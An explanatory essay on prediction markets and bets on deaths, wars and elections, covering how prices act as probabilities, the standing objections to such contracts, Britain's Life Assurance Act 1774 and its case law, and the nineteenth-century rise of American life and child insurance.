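# Disputes over betting on deaths, wars and elections, and what they imply for AI agents that trade

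## How a bet on a death or an election works, and the standing objections

An event contract pays a fixed sum if a stated event happens and nothing if it does not. The event may be an election result, a ceasefire, a hurricane or the death of a named person. People have made such bets for at least three centuries, at first through private wagers and insurance policies, and now largely on prediction markets, which are exchanges where event contracts trade at public prices. In its proposed rule *Prediction Markets; Public Interest Determinations* (2026), the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC), the US agency that regulates futures and event contracts, put 2025 trading on the prediction markets it oversees at more than $25 billion.

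Governments have banned some of these contracts, tolerated others and changed their minds about several. The arguments have changed much less than the law, and they now also apply to a new kind of trader, the AI agent. AI agents are programs built on AI models that pursue a goal with little step-by-step direction, and they may be able to influence the events they bet on.

### What a price of 30 cents means

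A contract that pays $1 if a certain candidate wins might trade at 30 cents. The buyer gains 70 cents if the candidate wins and loses the 30 cents otherwise. The trader on the other side puts up the remaining 70 cents and collects the $1 if the candidate loses.

If a buyer thinks the candidate's chance of winning is p, the buyer's expected profit is 0.70p − 0.30(1 − p), or p − 0.30. Anyone who puts the chance above 30 percent therefore expects to gain by buying, and anyone who puts it lower expects to gain by selling. Their orders move the price until the two sides balance, which is why people read 30 cents as a probability of roughly 30 percent. The CFTC contrasts this way of setting prices with sports gambling, where the gaming company typically controls the odds.

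Traders also have a financial reason to set their hopes aside. A trader who prefers Kamala Harris but expects Donald Trump to win does better by buying Trump. *Diversity, Efficiency, and Incentives in Political Prediction Markets* (2026) compared casual traders with heavy ones to test whether traders behave this way. It concluded that the price follows the volume of traders whose positions do not track their politics.

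The reading is still only approximate. Suppose every trader stakes the same sum and cares only about expected profit. At 30 cents, a buyer's dollar gets 3.33 contracts and a seller's dollar covers 1.43, so the market balances with three buyers to every seven sellers. We can then infer from the price only that 30 percent of traders think the chance is better than 30 percent. The average belief of all traders could lie anywhere from about 9 percent to about 51 percent. The economist Charles Manski argued in 2004 that little theory supported treating prices as probabilities. *Interpreting Prediction Market Prices as Probabilities* responds with conditions under which price and average belief coincide, and shows that the two are usually close in a broad class of models. Much depends on how traders feel about risk. Those who dislike it stake more the further their belief lies from the price, so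 the price depends on the strength of opinion as well as the number of people on each side.

Trading records support both the rule and the doubts. Moshrefi (2026), in *Prices, Probabilities, and Parlays*, examined 23 million trades on the winners of sports matches on the US exchange Kalshi. Prices matched actual frequencies in the middle of a contract's life but departed from them sharply near the end. Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe (2026), in *The Favorite–Longshot Bias in Prediction Markets*, used 588 million trades on Polymarket, another large exchange, to test whether buyers overpay for unlikely outcomes. Buyers of cheap contracts lost 6.3 cents on the dollar when every contract counted equally, but gained 4.1 cents when the economists first grouped related contracts by event.

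### The same contract as a hedge and as a bet

An importer expects to lose $10,000 if a candidate wins, because the candidate has promised a tariff. The importer hedges by buying 10,000 contracts for $3,000, which pay $10,000 if the candidate wins and nothing otherwise. The importer is then down $3,000 whatever the result, instead of facing an uncertain loss. A neighbour with no business at stake who buys 10,000 contracts at the same price is betting, and ends up either $7,000 richer or $3,000 poorer. The two purchases look the same in the contract and on the exchange's screen.

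The political philosopher Michael Sandel (2013), in *The Moral Economy of Speculation*, distinguishes a wheat farmer who sells a future crop at today's price from two people with no wheat who wager on that price. Life insurance can be divided in the same way, since a parent who insures his or her own life hopes to lose the bet, while a stranger who insures that life hopes to win it. This difference underlies the legal idea of insurable interest, which requires a person to have a family or financial stake in a life or thing before insuring it. Britain wrote the requirement into statute in the Life Assurance Act of 1774.

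### The objections and the usual replies

The oldest complaint is that these contracts are gambling. Sandel argues that a wager produces no mutual gain, because the winner's profit is the loser's loss and fees make the total negative. He adds that large rewards for betting demean productive work. Defenders answer that hedgers need someone to take the other side of their trades, and that people who never trade can use the price as a forecast.

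Moral hazard is a more alarming objection, because a contract that pays on a death gives its holder a reason to want the death and perhaps to arrange it. Even advocates take this seriously. Robin Hanson, an economist at George Mason University who has long promoted prediction markets, gave sabotage its own heading in a chapter on foul play in Hahn and Tetlock's *Information Markets*. The usual reply is that murder and sabotage are already crimes, with punishments that far outweigh the likely winnings, and that most holders could not influence the event.

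Other critics say that the trade degrades its subject, whether or not anyone acts on it. Economists call such disapproval repugnance when it is strong enough to restrict a trade that others willingly make. Roth (2007), in *Repugnance as a Constraint on Markets*, counted life insurance, gambling and prediction markets among the trades that have met with it. Alvin Roth, who designs markets, argues that repugnance limits what a designer can build, as technology does, and is hard to predict. For example, Californians voted in 1998 to ban horsemeat for human consumption but apparently left it legal in pet food. The standard reply is that both bettors consented and the person they bet on is no worse off. Roth observes that economists tend to expect such arguments to persuade people, but that many opponents of organ sales remain unpersuaded.

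Sandel (2013), in *Market Reasoning as Moral Reasoning*, objects that Roth accepts repugnance as a social fact without asking which instances are prejudice and which deserve respect. Sandel's own answer relies on the idea of corruption, that some goods and practices lose part of their worth when people price them. He is more tentative about bets on death. He grants that a person may have no reason to care if an unknown investor hopes for his or her death, so long as the investor does nothing about it, but suggests that such hopes damage the investor's character and a society that gets used to them. He also does not think corruption settles every case. With viatical settlements, in which a terminally ill person sells a life insurance policy to an investor who collects at death, he would weigh the corruption against the good that the cash does.

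Another objection concerns inside information. Officials, campaign staff or soldiers may know the answer before the public does, and they can take money from traders who don't. Hanson replies that prediction markets are meant to extract such knowledge. Hanson (2007), *Insider Trading and Prediction Markets*, warns that rules against insider trading, whatever their effect on investment in companies, may discourage firms from trying these markets. When asked about terrorists betting on their own plans, he told Reason (2003), a libertarian magazine, that they would be "giving up information to gain money". That information can help if somebody reads the price in time to act on it, but this does little for the traders who lose money or for an employer whose secret has leaked.

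Another objection is that traders can manipulate the price to mislead people who rely on it. A candidate's backers might buy heavily to make victory look likely. *Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) cites research on bandwagon effects, in which visible signals such as polls shift votes, as a reason to take this seriously. Defenders reply that a false price attracts traders who can profit from correcting it. If backers pay 50 cents for contracts worth 30 cents, sellers expect to make 20 cents on each, and they will keep selling until the backers run out of money or give up.

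The last recurring complaint is that the trade exploits the weak. Sandel (2005) argues in the lecture *Markets, Morals, and Civic Life* that a desperate person's consent to a sale may not be free. The usual answer is that removing the option leaves that person worse off, and that regulation can deal with abuses. Sandel notes that this objection, unlike the objection about corruption, disappears if background conditions are fair. The evidence on small bettors is mixed. Sandel points out elsewhere that state lotteries advertise hardest in poor neighbourhoods, but Cardozo and Rivero-Wildemauwe found that the Polymarket accounts most inclined to buy longshots earned about the same returns as other accounts.

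These complaints need different remedies, but people often confuse them in disputes. *Manipulation, Informed Trading, and Regulation in Leveraged Event-Linked Markets* (2026) lists four ways to profit from an event contract: forecasting better than others, having private information, moving the price, and influencing the event or its official resolution. A measure against one may do nothing about another. For example, an exchange can make its price index very hard to manipulate without changing the reward for bribing a participant in the event.

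### When it pays to cause the event

The moral hazard objection can be put as an inequality. Someone holds q contracts, each paying $1 if an event of probability p occurs, so the holding is worth q × p on average. An act that raises the probability by d makes it worth q × (p + d). The act therefore gains the holder q × d, whatever the contracts originally cost. Let c stand for everything the act costs, including expected punishment, which is the chance of getting caught times the severity of the penalty. In money terms the act pays when

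q × d > c.

Suppose the holder has bought 50,000 contracts at 30 cents each, for $15,000, and can raise the event's probability from 0.3 to 0.7. Then d is 0.4, and acting raises the expected value of the holding by $20,000, from $15,000 to $35,000. If acting carries a 1 percent risk of a penalty the holder would pay $1 million to avoid, c is $10,000 and acting is profitable on average. If the risk is 5 percent, c is $50,000 and acting loses money on average.

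Killing for such a sum looks like a bad trade. With a 10 percent risk of a life sentence, which the holder would pay $5 million to escape, c is $500,000, and the holder would need more than 1.25 million contracts. But this reasoning applies only to acts that are dangerous for the person who commits them. For a spokesperson who can choose whether to say a particular word in a speech, c is close to zero. For an employer that collects insurance when its workers die, a case Sandel discusses, c could even be negative, because the act might consist of spending less on safety, which saves money.

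*Settlement Manipulation in Prediction Markets* (2026) found that the inequality holds in very short-term contracts on an asset's price. A trader who holds the contract trades the asset just before settlement to push its price to the side of the line that pays. When the price is already near the line, a small push can produce a large d, and the main cost is the loss on those last trades. This is outcome manipulation, which means changing an event to profit from a contract on it.

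If the holder is hedging, and so also loses an amount L when the event happens, the gain from causing it is (q − L) × d. The importer with 10,000 contracts and $10,000 at stake gains nothing by helping the candidate, while the neighbour with the same contracts but no stake gains $4,000 if d is 0.4. The requirement of an insurable interest rests on this arithmetic, but the rule leaves a gap, since someone who insures a $10,000 stake for $100,000 is mostly betting. Full cover also removes the importer's financial reason to prevent the event.

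Thin markets, where few people are willing to trade, weaken the incentive because they limit q. Each contract a would-be saboteur buys raises the price of the next. If the price starts at 30 cents and climbs one cent for every 1,000 contracts bought, a saboteur who knows the true chance will be 70 percent stops buying at 70 cents, with 40,000 contracts at an average price of 50 cents and an expected profit of $8,000 before counting c. If the price climbs a cent for every 100 contracts, the saboteur gets only 4,000 contracts and the profit falls to $800. A cap on each trader's stake has a similar effect. The Iowa Electronic Markets, an older venue run by the University of Iowa, limited each trader to $500. At 30 cents a contract, that buys about 1,670 contracts, for an expected profit of about $670 if d is 0.4.

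Without a cap on position size, it takes little money to move the price in a market too small to reward sabotage. As the market grows, its price becomes harder to manipulate, but manipulating the outcome becomes more profitable. Borrowing adds to that incentive, since a trader who can buy five times as many contracts with the same $15,000 can gain five times as much by interfering with the outcome.

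### What it takes to say that an argument moved policy

Many people have made these objections, and lawmakers have restricted many of these contracts, but that does not prove that the objections caused the restrictions. An argument counts as having changed policy only if it appears in the text of the law, ruling or order, or in the decision-makers' recorded reasons, and only after other possible causes have been considered.

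US commodities law explicitly addresses manipulation and control. It requires exchanges to list only contracts "not readily susceptible to manipulation", and one of its definitions covers occurrences "beyond the control of the parties". A rule added to the same statute in 2010 lets the CFTC bar event contracts involving terrorism, assassination or war if it finds them contrary to the public interest. That list could reflect repugnance, moral hazard or fear of leaks, and determining which requires looking at what legislators said at the time.

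Critics also tend to raise several objections at once. According to the economist Rajiv Sethi, when the Pentagon's planned market in Middle Eastern events collapsed in 2003, opponents complained that terrorists might profit from their own attacks, that they might bet to mislead intelligence agencies, and that the whole idea was grotesque. Senator Chris Murphy's BETS OFF Act combines objections too. *Prediction Markets Are the Latest Sign of Our Spiritual Disintegration*, from Murphy's office, describes the bill as a ban on markets in government actions, war, and events that one person knows about or controls. The bill is good evidence of what Murphy argued, but not of what persuades Congress.

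Roth warns that repugnance is often accompanied by other motives, as in life insurance. Insurers have lobbied against investors who buy up policies, often arguing that nobody should profit from a death. They also had a financial motive, because they had set premiums expecting many customers to let their policies lapse, and investors keep the policies they buy in force.

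## Wagers on lives in Britain and the Life Assurance Act of 1774

Betting on strangers' deaths grew out of ordinary lending. Merchants in Genoa and other Mediterranean ports bought the first life insurance in the early fifteenth century, as part of the cover on ships that carried slaves. By the middle of the century, lenders were insuring the lives of their borrowers, including rulers. *Betting on the Lives of Strangers* (Martin, 2010) traces large Genoese policies on Pope Nicholas V and the King of Aragon to such loans. People who had lent these men nothing then bought policies on them as bets.

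Susan Lorde Martin, a professor of legal studies, relies for this on Geoffrey Clark's *Betting on Lives* (1999), the main history of the English life insurance trade, which also describes the early bans. The Venetian Senate forbade wagers on the pope's life and cancelled many existing ones. From 1494 Genoa required its Senate's approval for any policy or wager on the life of anyone on a list of eminent people, from the pope and the emperor down to bishops. Barcelona prohibited life insurance, as did Philip II in the Low Countries, and Louis XIV's marine code restricted it in France. These laws may not be early versions of the British one, because Clark treats both the motives behind the bans and their effect as open questions in his reply to a review of the book in Reviews in History. He knew the bans mainly from the texts of the laws, and thought historians might yet find illicit markets.

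Parliament imposed a sixpence stamp duty on life insurance in England from 1694 but never banned it. For the next eighty years, anyone could insure anyone else's life.

### The London trade

By the 1760s Londoners could bet on deaths, elections and wars at Lloyd's, a coffee house used mainly for ship insurance. Underwriters there signed policies, accepting the risk in return for a premium. In 1768 the *London Chronicle* printed some of their prices. For £7 an underwriter would promise to pay £100 if Alderman Bond died within the year, which is equivalent to buying an event contract at 7 cents. A policy on John Wilkes, the radical politician, cost 5 per cent, on condition that he stayed in prison. A policy on war with France or Spain within a year cost 8 guineas per £100 insured (a guinea was £1.05), and the price for Wilkes's election for Middlesex had ranged from 20 to 70 guineas.

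The *Chronicle*'s writer thought speculation on these subjects, including the two men's lives, excusable up to a point. He wanted the government to step in over two other policies. One cost half a guinea per cent and would pay if two leading peers were beheaded. The other would pay if Parliament dissolved within a year. His objection therefore didn't depend simply on whether a bet involved a death.

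The *Chronicle*'s list is good evidence because a contemporary published it, with prices. Many of the famous stories are weaker evidence because they come from the Victorian writer John Francis, whose *Annals, Anecdotes and Legends* (1853) also reprinted the list. Francis wrote that speculators insured the life of the prime minister Robert Walpole for many thousands of pounds, at premiums that rose when mobs or impeachment threatened him, and that they paid 25 per cent against George II's return from the battle of Dettingen. Both stories are plausible, and the Law Commission, the official body that reviews English law, cites Clark for policies on the same two men. But Francis was writing about eighty years after the trade became illegal, and he made mistakes. He wrote that after the rising of 1745, speculators who stood to gain from the execution of a Jacobite prisoner, Lord Nithsdale, were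 furious when he escaped from the Tower, but Nithsdale escaped in 1716, after an earlier rising. In another story, Lord March bet that Sir William Codrington would die before a Mr Pigot, and won his money in court although Pigot was already dead. On those terms March should have lost, so Francis probably reversed the bet.

Francis also wrote that in 1765 more than 800 German refugees, including women and children, lay in the open without food in Goodman's Fields in east London, after the speculator who had brought them to England deserted them. Several died on the third day, he wrote, and gamblers bet on how many would die within the week, before charity provided food, shelter and the means to emigrate. Francis named his sources for the prices at Lloyd's but gave none for these wagers. They may have happened, since people were betting on almost everything else, but an unsourced account written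 88 years later is not enough to establish that they did.

The charge that the trade killed people rests mostly on Thomas Mortimer, who wrote *Every Man His Own Broker*, a popular guide to the stock market. According to Mortimer, gamblers opened policies on well-known people as soon as a newspaper reported them dangerously ill, and the price rose as servants and doctors passed on bad news. He claimed that patients who saw their lives quoted at 90 per cent despaired and died sooner. Mortimer added this passage only after 1782, when the trade had been illegal for years, though earlier editions had attacked the same practice. He had lost a fortune among the stockjobbers he was denouncing, and he did not name any patients. The Law Commission's *Insurance Contract Law* (2015) also reports a widespread belief that reading the odds hastened deaths, but traces it only to an insurance handbook of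 1901.

Mortimer's guide also contains an early complaint about inside information. He wrote that an ambassador insured £30,000 on Minorca when he already had word that the island had fallen, and that underwriters went on taking premiums from him until the news became public.

Clark's own archival research gives a less lurid picture. He found plenty of speculation in the records of life insurance societies, even among people who bought small policies. But some societies served widows and orphans, and he also found networks of relatives, servants and neighbours who bought and sold policies on each other's lives, probably as security for loans. A policy on someone outside the family was therefore often a sensible way to secure a loan, which made it hard to write a law that would stop the bets without also blocking the loans.

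### New Lloyd's turns against the trade

On 4 March 1774 the underwriters at New Lloyd's passed a resolution against "shameful Practices", meaning speculative insurance on lives and on government securities. Some of the more respectable underwriters had set up there five years earlier, after leaving the old coffee house, where gamblers were damaging everyone's reputation. Cunningham's *The Industrial Revolution* quotes their reasoning. Insuring a stranger's life, they argued, endangered the person, who would know that someone had picked him out "for that inhuman purpose", and it made the underwriter "virtually an accessory in a species of slow murder". The subscribers were to refuse such policies and show "a proper resentment" to any broker who offered one.

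The murder victim in this resolution dies of knowing that people have bet on his death, as in Mortimer's account, rather than from a direct attack. The underwriters also had business reasons for speaking so strongly. They earned their living from merchants who needed to trust them, and they were recruiting new subscribers for the Royal Exchange. Membership more than doubled between the end of 1771 and April 1774. The resolution carried no penalty and bound nobody outside the room. It is excellent evidence of what underwriters wanted the public to think of them, but weak evidence that bets were killing people, since it cites no deaths.

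### What the Act requires

In the preamble to the *Life Assurance Act 1774*, Parliament gave one reason for passing the Act, that insurance by people with no interest in the life or event had "introduced a mischievous kind of gaming". The Act has four short sections.

Section 1 bans insurance on a life, "or on any other event or events whatsoever", if the person who is to benefit has no interest in it, or if the policy is a form of gaming or wagering. A policy that breaks the rule is void. The words about other events extend the ban to the bets on wars, elections and dissolutions in the *Chronicle*'s list. Parliament left judges to define "interest".

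Section 2 of the Act requires a policy to name the people who have the interest, or the people it is meant to benefit. Without such a rule, a gambler could buy a policy through a broker or a friend and stay anonymous. A similar rule for ships and goods followed in 1788, which the Law Commission says was meant to make it easier to check that the people named had a valid interest.

Under Section 3, the insured can recover no more than the value of the interest, whether from one insurer or several. A lender who is owed £500 and insures the borrower's life for £5,000 can therefore collect only £500. This cap keeps the payout, q, at or below the holder's loss, L, so the lender gains nothing by hastening the borrower's death.

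Section 4 exempts genuine insurance on ships, goods and merchandise. The Marine Insurance Act of 1745 already covered ships and their cargoes, and voided policies made without an insurable interest.

The Act's only sanction was that the holder of a bad policy could not enforce it. It set up no inspector and created no crime. In 1904 a court held that such policies were illegal as well as void, so a buyer might not even recover the premiums. The insurer is best placed to stop a bad policy, but it has some reason to sell one. Davey's *Insurable Interest as Insurance Regulation* quotes the insurance lawyer Robert Merkin, who pointed out in 1980 that an English insurer has no legal duty to check for an interest and benefits by keeping the premiums if it fails to check.

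### How judges applied it

Gambling continued for a while after the Act. Francis wrote that bets on the Duchess of Kingston's bigamy trial reached an incredible scale, although the underwriters knew they were breaking the Act. The Act was tested over the Chevalier d'Éon, a French soldier and diplomat in London whose sex had become a public controversy. One form of policy promised 100 guineas for every 35 staked if d'Éon proved to be a woman.

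A first trial in 1777 turned on the facts. *Memoirs of the Chevalier D'Eon* reproduces the charge to the jury by Lord Mansfield, the Lord Chief Justice. The defence had suggested that the plaintiff was sure of the answer when he laid the bet. Mansfield told the jurors that the evidence pointed the other way, since the French court itself had still believed d'Éon to be a man. The jury found for the plaintiff, after witnesses swore that d'Éon was a woman. (Doctors who examined the body in 1810 found that d'Éon was anatomically male, so the verdict had settled the bet on the wrong outcome.)

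In *Roebuck v Hamerton* (1778) the bet took the form of an insurance policy, with a premium and signatures underneath. Mansfield held that it fell under the Act, although nobody's life was at issue, because the buyers had no interest in the event beyond the money. *Da Costa v Jones*, in the same year, concerned a wager between two men without a policy. Mansfield refused to enforce that wager too, but on a different ground. *Wagers And Gaming Continued*, a chapter of an American treatise on contracts, states the rule that a wager is void if it tends to affect the feelings or interests of third persons or leads to indecent examinations, and cites the d'Éon wager as an example.

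The two cases together show that the Act applied to insurance, or to what *Paterson v Powell* (1832) described as gaming in the disguise of insurance, but not to bets made openly as bets. Judges could still refuse to hear a case about a wager, but only if the wager harmed or exposed somebody. Parliament closed most of this gap with the Gaming Act of 1845, which made all wagers unenforceable in England.

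Two later cases settled when the interest must exist. In *Godsall v Boldero* (1807), a creditor had insured the life of the prime minister William Pitt, who died with heavy debts. Pitt's executors repaid the creditor from money voted by Parliament, and the insurer then refused to pay. The court ruled for the insurer. A US judge, in an opinion published on Casemine, explained that the policy was in substance an indemnity against losing the debt, so payment of the debt barred the claim. This reasoning applies the cap in section 3 as of the day of the claim. The decision was unpopular with insurers even though it protected them, and many life offices went on paying without asking whether the interest had lasted.

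*Dalby v The India and London Life Assurance Company* overturned that reading in 1854. An insurer called Anchor had sold a clergyman, the Reverend Wright, policies worth £3,000 on the life of the Duke of Cambridge. To spread the risk, Anchor bought a £1,000 policy on the Duke from India and London. Wright later gave up his policies in return for an annuity, so Anchor no longer stood to lose by the Duke's death, but it kept paying the premiums on its own policy. When the Duke died, India and London refused to pay, and the court found for Anchor. According to the *Compendium of Insurance Law*, the judges in *Dalby* read section 1 as requiring an interest only when the holder takes out the policy, not at the time of the loss.

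There is a fair argument for requiring an interest only when a life policy begins. A life insurer charges premiums based on the full sum for years. Under *Godsall* it could keep that money and then escape payment by proving that the insured debt had been repaid. *Dalby* treats a life policy as a promise to pay a fixed sum in return for premiums, and holds the insurer to it. In marine insurance, by contrast, a shipowner needs an interest when the ship is lost but may have had none when the policy began.

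But the rule in *Dalby* does not fully protect against moral hazard. While Wright's policies were in force, the Duke's death would have cost Anchor £3,000 and brought in £1,000, a net loss of £2,000. Once Anchor had cancelled them, L fell to zero while q stayed at £1,000, so it stood to gain £1,000 from his death. The same thing happens when a lender collects the loan and keeps the policy, or when a business insures a partner who later leaves. The rule also doesn't stop people from insuring their own lives and selling the policies to strangers, a practice that the US Supreme Court allowed in *Grigsby v. Russell* (1911). The Act still prevents a stranger from taking out a policy on someone's life, but it no longer guarantees that the person who holds a policy has a financial interest in the insured staying alive.

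The cap in section 3 still limited some claims. In *Hebdon v West* (1863), Hebdon worked for a bank on a seven-year contract at £600 a year and owed it £4,700. The senior partner had promised not to call in the loan during his own lifetime, and Hebdon insured the partner's life with two companies. The first paid him £5,000 and the second refused. The judges held that his salary gave him an insurable interest but the promise about the loan did not. About five years' salary came to some £3,000, less than the first company had already paid him, so he got nothing from the second.

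### What moved Parliament

The text of the 1774 Act suggests that Parliament passed it to curb gambling. The preamble mentions no other reason, and section 1 also covers policies on "any other event", which does little to prevent murder but a good deal to prevent gaming. The strongest evidence is a comparison with the 1745 Act on ships, whose preamble states that "great numbers of ships, with their cargoes, have been fraudulently lost or destroyed". Parliament had therefore cited moral hazard, as something it knew from experience, in an insurance statute only 29 years earlier, but it made no such complaint about lives in 1774.

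However, the word "mischievous" may have been meant to cover harm to the people insured, and members of Parliament who read newspapers would have seen the argument about frightened invalids. The New Lloyd's resolution shows that people in the City had this fear in the same months. No record makes clear whether the resolution helped bring about the Act or the underwriters saw the Act coming. Francis thought that money staked on lives might explain many unsolved murders, but he gave no example. Parliament most likely acted against a gambling craze that had become embarrassing, at a time when the leading underwriters were glad to be rid of it, and fear for the insured probably played a smaller part.

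The Act was poorly suited to preventing murder, if that was Parliament's aim. In *Dial M for moral hazard* (2014), James Davey, a professor of insurance law, compared the Act's assumptions with evidence on people who killed for life insurance money. Such murders are rare, but he found them in every social class and every kind of relationship, including marriages. The insurable interest rule treats a spouse as a safe person to hold a policy, and Davey calls the world it presupposes "total fantasy". Still, the rule may have prevented other murders by stopping strangers from taking out policies, and a study of actual killings cannot count those.

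The Act is still in force. The complaint now is that it forbids too much, because it gets in the way of useful cover on children and unmarried partners. The Law Commission published a draft bill to replace the rules for life insurance in June 2018, but had not published its final recommendations by August 2026. Parliament has meanwhile dropped the hostility to gaming expressed in the Act's preamble. Since September 2007, the Gambling Act 2005 has allowed winning bettors to sue bookmakers for their money, but a life policy taken out by someone with no interest in the life insured remains void.

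## How life insurance became respectable in the United States, 1840–1911

American courts adopted the English rule that nobody may insure a stranger's life for profit. But in the early nineteenth century many Americans also disapproved of men insuring their own lives for their wives and children, which the 1774 Act did not prohibit.

Reason's *When Buying Life Insurance Was Deemed Immoral*, a review of sociologist Viviana Zelizer's reissued *Morals and Markets* (1979), describes the objections to life insurance. One critic asked whether a man had the right to make "the continuance of his life the basis of a bargain". Religious traditionalists thought families should trust in God's providence. Others expected life insurance to encourage murder, as fire insurance had encouraged arson. The New York Times argued that life insurance would weaken the habits of economy and hard work. A savings bank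 president, who was competing with insurers for the same money, agreed, saying that God used the fear of poverty to make people save. Wives were among the strongest opponents. Some feared that a policy would tempt fate, and many regarded the payout as "blood money".

A widow who refused a life insurance payout as blood money objected to taking any money for her husband's death. Her objection was repugnance rather than moral hazard, the risk that the money would tempt her to kill him, so a rule about who may hold a policy doesn't address it.

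### Sales before and after 1840

The historian Sharon Ann Murphy counts 26 companies that offered life insurance to the American public between 1787 and 1837. Few lasted more than a couple of years. Her figures for insurance in force, the total that companies would owe if every insured person died, show how quickly this changed.

| Year | Life insurance in force |
|---|---|
| 1830 | about $600,000 |
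| 1840 | just under $5 million |
| 1845 | $14.5 million |
| 1850 | just under $100 million |
| 1862 | almost $200 million |
| 1865 | just under $600 million |
| 1871 | $2 billion |
| 1905 | about $20 billion |

The total grew about twentyfold in the 1840s but only doubled in the next twelve years. It tripled during the Civil War, when several large companies agreed to cover soldiers for an extra premium of 2 to 5 per cent. Most of them roughly broke even on those policies and gained much goodwill. The depression of the 1870s followed. Between 1868 and 1877, 98 companies went out of business, and the total did not pass its old peak until 1888.

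### Zelizer's explanation

Zelizer wanted to explain why life insurance, a legal and useful product, sold badly before 1840 and well afterwards. Property insurance was already widespread, so Americans had no general objection to insurance. In *Human Values and the Market* (1978), she argues that many people saw life insurance as a profanation because it turned death, a sacred event, into a commodity. She draws on the German sociologist Georg Simmel. In her summary of his view, older societies had put prices on people, through slavery or compensation for a killing, but this came to seem degrading as respect for the individual grew.

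From the 1830s insurers responded by largely replacing financial arguments with appeals to piety and fatherly duty. A typical pitch promised that a policy would dry the orphans' tears. Another called life insurance the "pure, ripe fruit of absolute unselfishness", since the man who paid for it would never collect. Salesmen told men without policies that they were selfishly leaving their families to starve. By the late nineteenth century most people accepted that a death could have a price, but Zelizer denies that this made death an ordinary commodity. She argues that life insurance had become a new ritual for facing death.

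### Widows' rights, mutual companies, agents and wages

Zelizer's account fits what insurers said better than it fits the timing of the industry's growth. Murphy argues in *Investing in Life* that earlier scholars exaggerated the clergy's opposition, and even the Reason review acknowledges that many prominent ministers endorsed life insurance. Buyers in the 1820s also had a practical reason to hesitate, since policies might not pay out for thirty years and most of the companies selling them soon closed.

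Insurers hoped to protect wives, but the law had made this difficult. A married woman could not make a contract, so she could not insure her husband. If he insured himself for her benefit, the policy became part of his estate and his creditors could take the money. Companies also followed the old doctrine that affection was not an insurable interest, so a wife had to show a financial stake in her husband's life.

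New York changed its law on 1 April 1840, after a campaign led by an insurer, the New York Life and Trust. A wife could now insure her husband in her own name with his assent. Creditors could not claim the payout unless the premiums exceeded $300 a year, roughly the yearly premium for a man of 40 on a $10,000 policy, the maximum. If she died first, the protection passed to her children. Insurers and courts also read the law as excusing wives from proving a financial interest in their husbands' lives. Maryland had copied the law word for word by December, and new companies in states without such a law often wrote its terms into their charters.

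The panic of 1837 made investors cautious, and between 1838 and 1846 only one life insurer managed to raise the capital it needed by selling stock. A mutual company, which returns its profits to policyholders, could start with very little capital, but it had to sell many policies quickly to cover its death claims. By 1850 three mutuals held more than half of all the insurance in force. They advertised heavily and sent out agents, whereas older firms had waited for customers to come in. Zelizer sees the agents as a response to customers' resistance, while Murphy sees them as a way to reach the sales volume that a mutual needed.

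Dependence on wages probably explains much of the underlying demand. A farmer's family could keep working the farm after he died, but a clerk's family lost his salary. Murphy argues in *Protecting Middle-Class Families* that people who depended on a regular income turned to life insurance during the panic and the depression of 1839–43. Cities grew too gradually to explain a sudden jump, but the panic came at the right time.

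Cultural attitudes alone are unlikely to explain why life insurance sales slowed after 1849, because Americans' feelings about death probably did not change suddenly that year. Stock companies had lobbied New York to restrict their mutual rivals, and in 1849 the state began requiring $100,000 in capital from new insurers. Two years later, it began requiring a deposit of the same size from all life insurers. Twelve out-of-state companies left, and Murphy holds these laws largely responsible for a decade of stagnant sales.

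New York's 1840 law and the new mutuals therefore best explain when sales took off, while Zelizer better explains how insurers won people over. The two accounts overlap in that law, because protecting the money from most creditors and treating marriage as a sufficient interest gave the money the family meaning that salesmen were advertising.

### The fight over insuring poor children

In the mid-1870s three companies, John Hancock, Metropolitan and Prudential, began selling industrial insurance, small policies for working-class families. Agents collected weekly premiums, which started at five cents, at the door and often asked for no medical examination. The companies insured children as well as wage earners, and by 1895 about 1.5 million American children under ten had policies.

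Critics said that parents were letting these children die for the money. *Child Insurance*, a newspaper editorial of the period, quoted a Tennessee health official who believed that many children in Nashville had died for lack of proper treatment, and that some parents had murdered theirs. The chairman of a special committee in Massachusetts said that the usual methods were starvation and not calling a doctor, and that these seldom led to convictions. Athelstan Braxton Hicks, a London coroner, made a similar charge in 1889. The next year he testified to a House of Lords committee, where witnesses also discussed a woman in Deptford who had taken out multiple policies and poisoned three people.

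Massachusetts reformers asked the state legislature in 1895 to ban insurance on children under ten. The insurance companies hired John D. Long, a former governor, to oppose the bill. In his closing argument, *The Insurance of Children*, Long pointed out that the petitioners had withdrawn their initial charge of murder and were left with about a dozen cases of neglect, mostly hearsay. In two of the worst cases, those of the Cressey and Finn families, the children who died had never been insured. In another, the insurer had refused to pay the woman who looked after a child because she was not a relative and so had no insurable interest.

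Long's main argument was about the size of the policies. A five-cent policy paid $15 if the child died in the first year, and one company's average payment on a child was $28. A cheap funeral cost about $25. The parent's gain from the death, q − L in the earlier notation, was therefore about $3 on the average payment, and if the child died in the first year the parent lost about $10.

This is a good answer for most families, but not in every case. The payout on the same five-cent policy rose to $115 after age ten. A parent willing to leave the burial to the city had no funeral to pay for, so L was zero. Neglect, unlike poison, costs nothing and is hard to prove.

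Long also told the committee that insured children died at a lower rate than uninsured ones. That proves little, because families who could find five cents every week were probably better off. One of his witnesses, who ran poor relief in Lowell, said hardly any paupers' children had insurance. A charity visitor in South Boston gave better evidence. He thought 40 per cent of the children he helped were insured and could not recall a suspicious case. The strongest evidence came from the Massachusetts Society for the Prevention of Cruelty to Children, whose secretary now backed the ban. In 1891 the society had looked for parents who insured children with such intent and found no evidence of any.

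Other governments had reached much the same view. By Long's account, British inquiries in 1846, 1854, 1874 and 1891 had each led to wider permission, and Ohio, Connecticut and Ontario had investigated and declined to act. New York and Illinois rejected a ban but limited the amount a parent could buy. A cap is a sensible answer to moral hazard because it keeps q close to L. The caps had little effect on insurers, who already applied similar limits.

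The Massachusetts bill failed, as did most of the others, though Colorado did pass a ban. The weak evidence was only part of the reason. The three companies insured 500,000 people in Massachusetts, more than a fifth of the population, and submitted about 50,000 signatures against the bill, while its supporters had five or six thousand. Long also argued that the bill violated equal rights, because a rich man could insure a child of eleven for $10,000 but a labourer could not insure a three-year-old for $28. He warned that families would fall back on unregulated burial clubs or paupers' graves. Long was arguing as an advocate, and his arguments don't show how far the bill failed on its merits and how far because of the companies' power. Three years later, legislators took up another bill on insuring children, the Massachusetts House of Representatives' *1898 House Bill 0300*.

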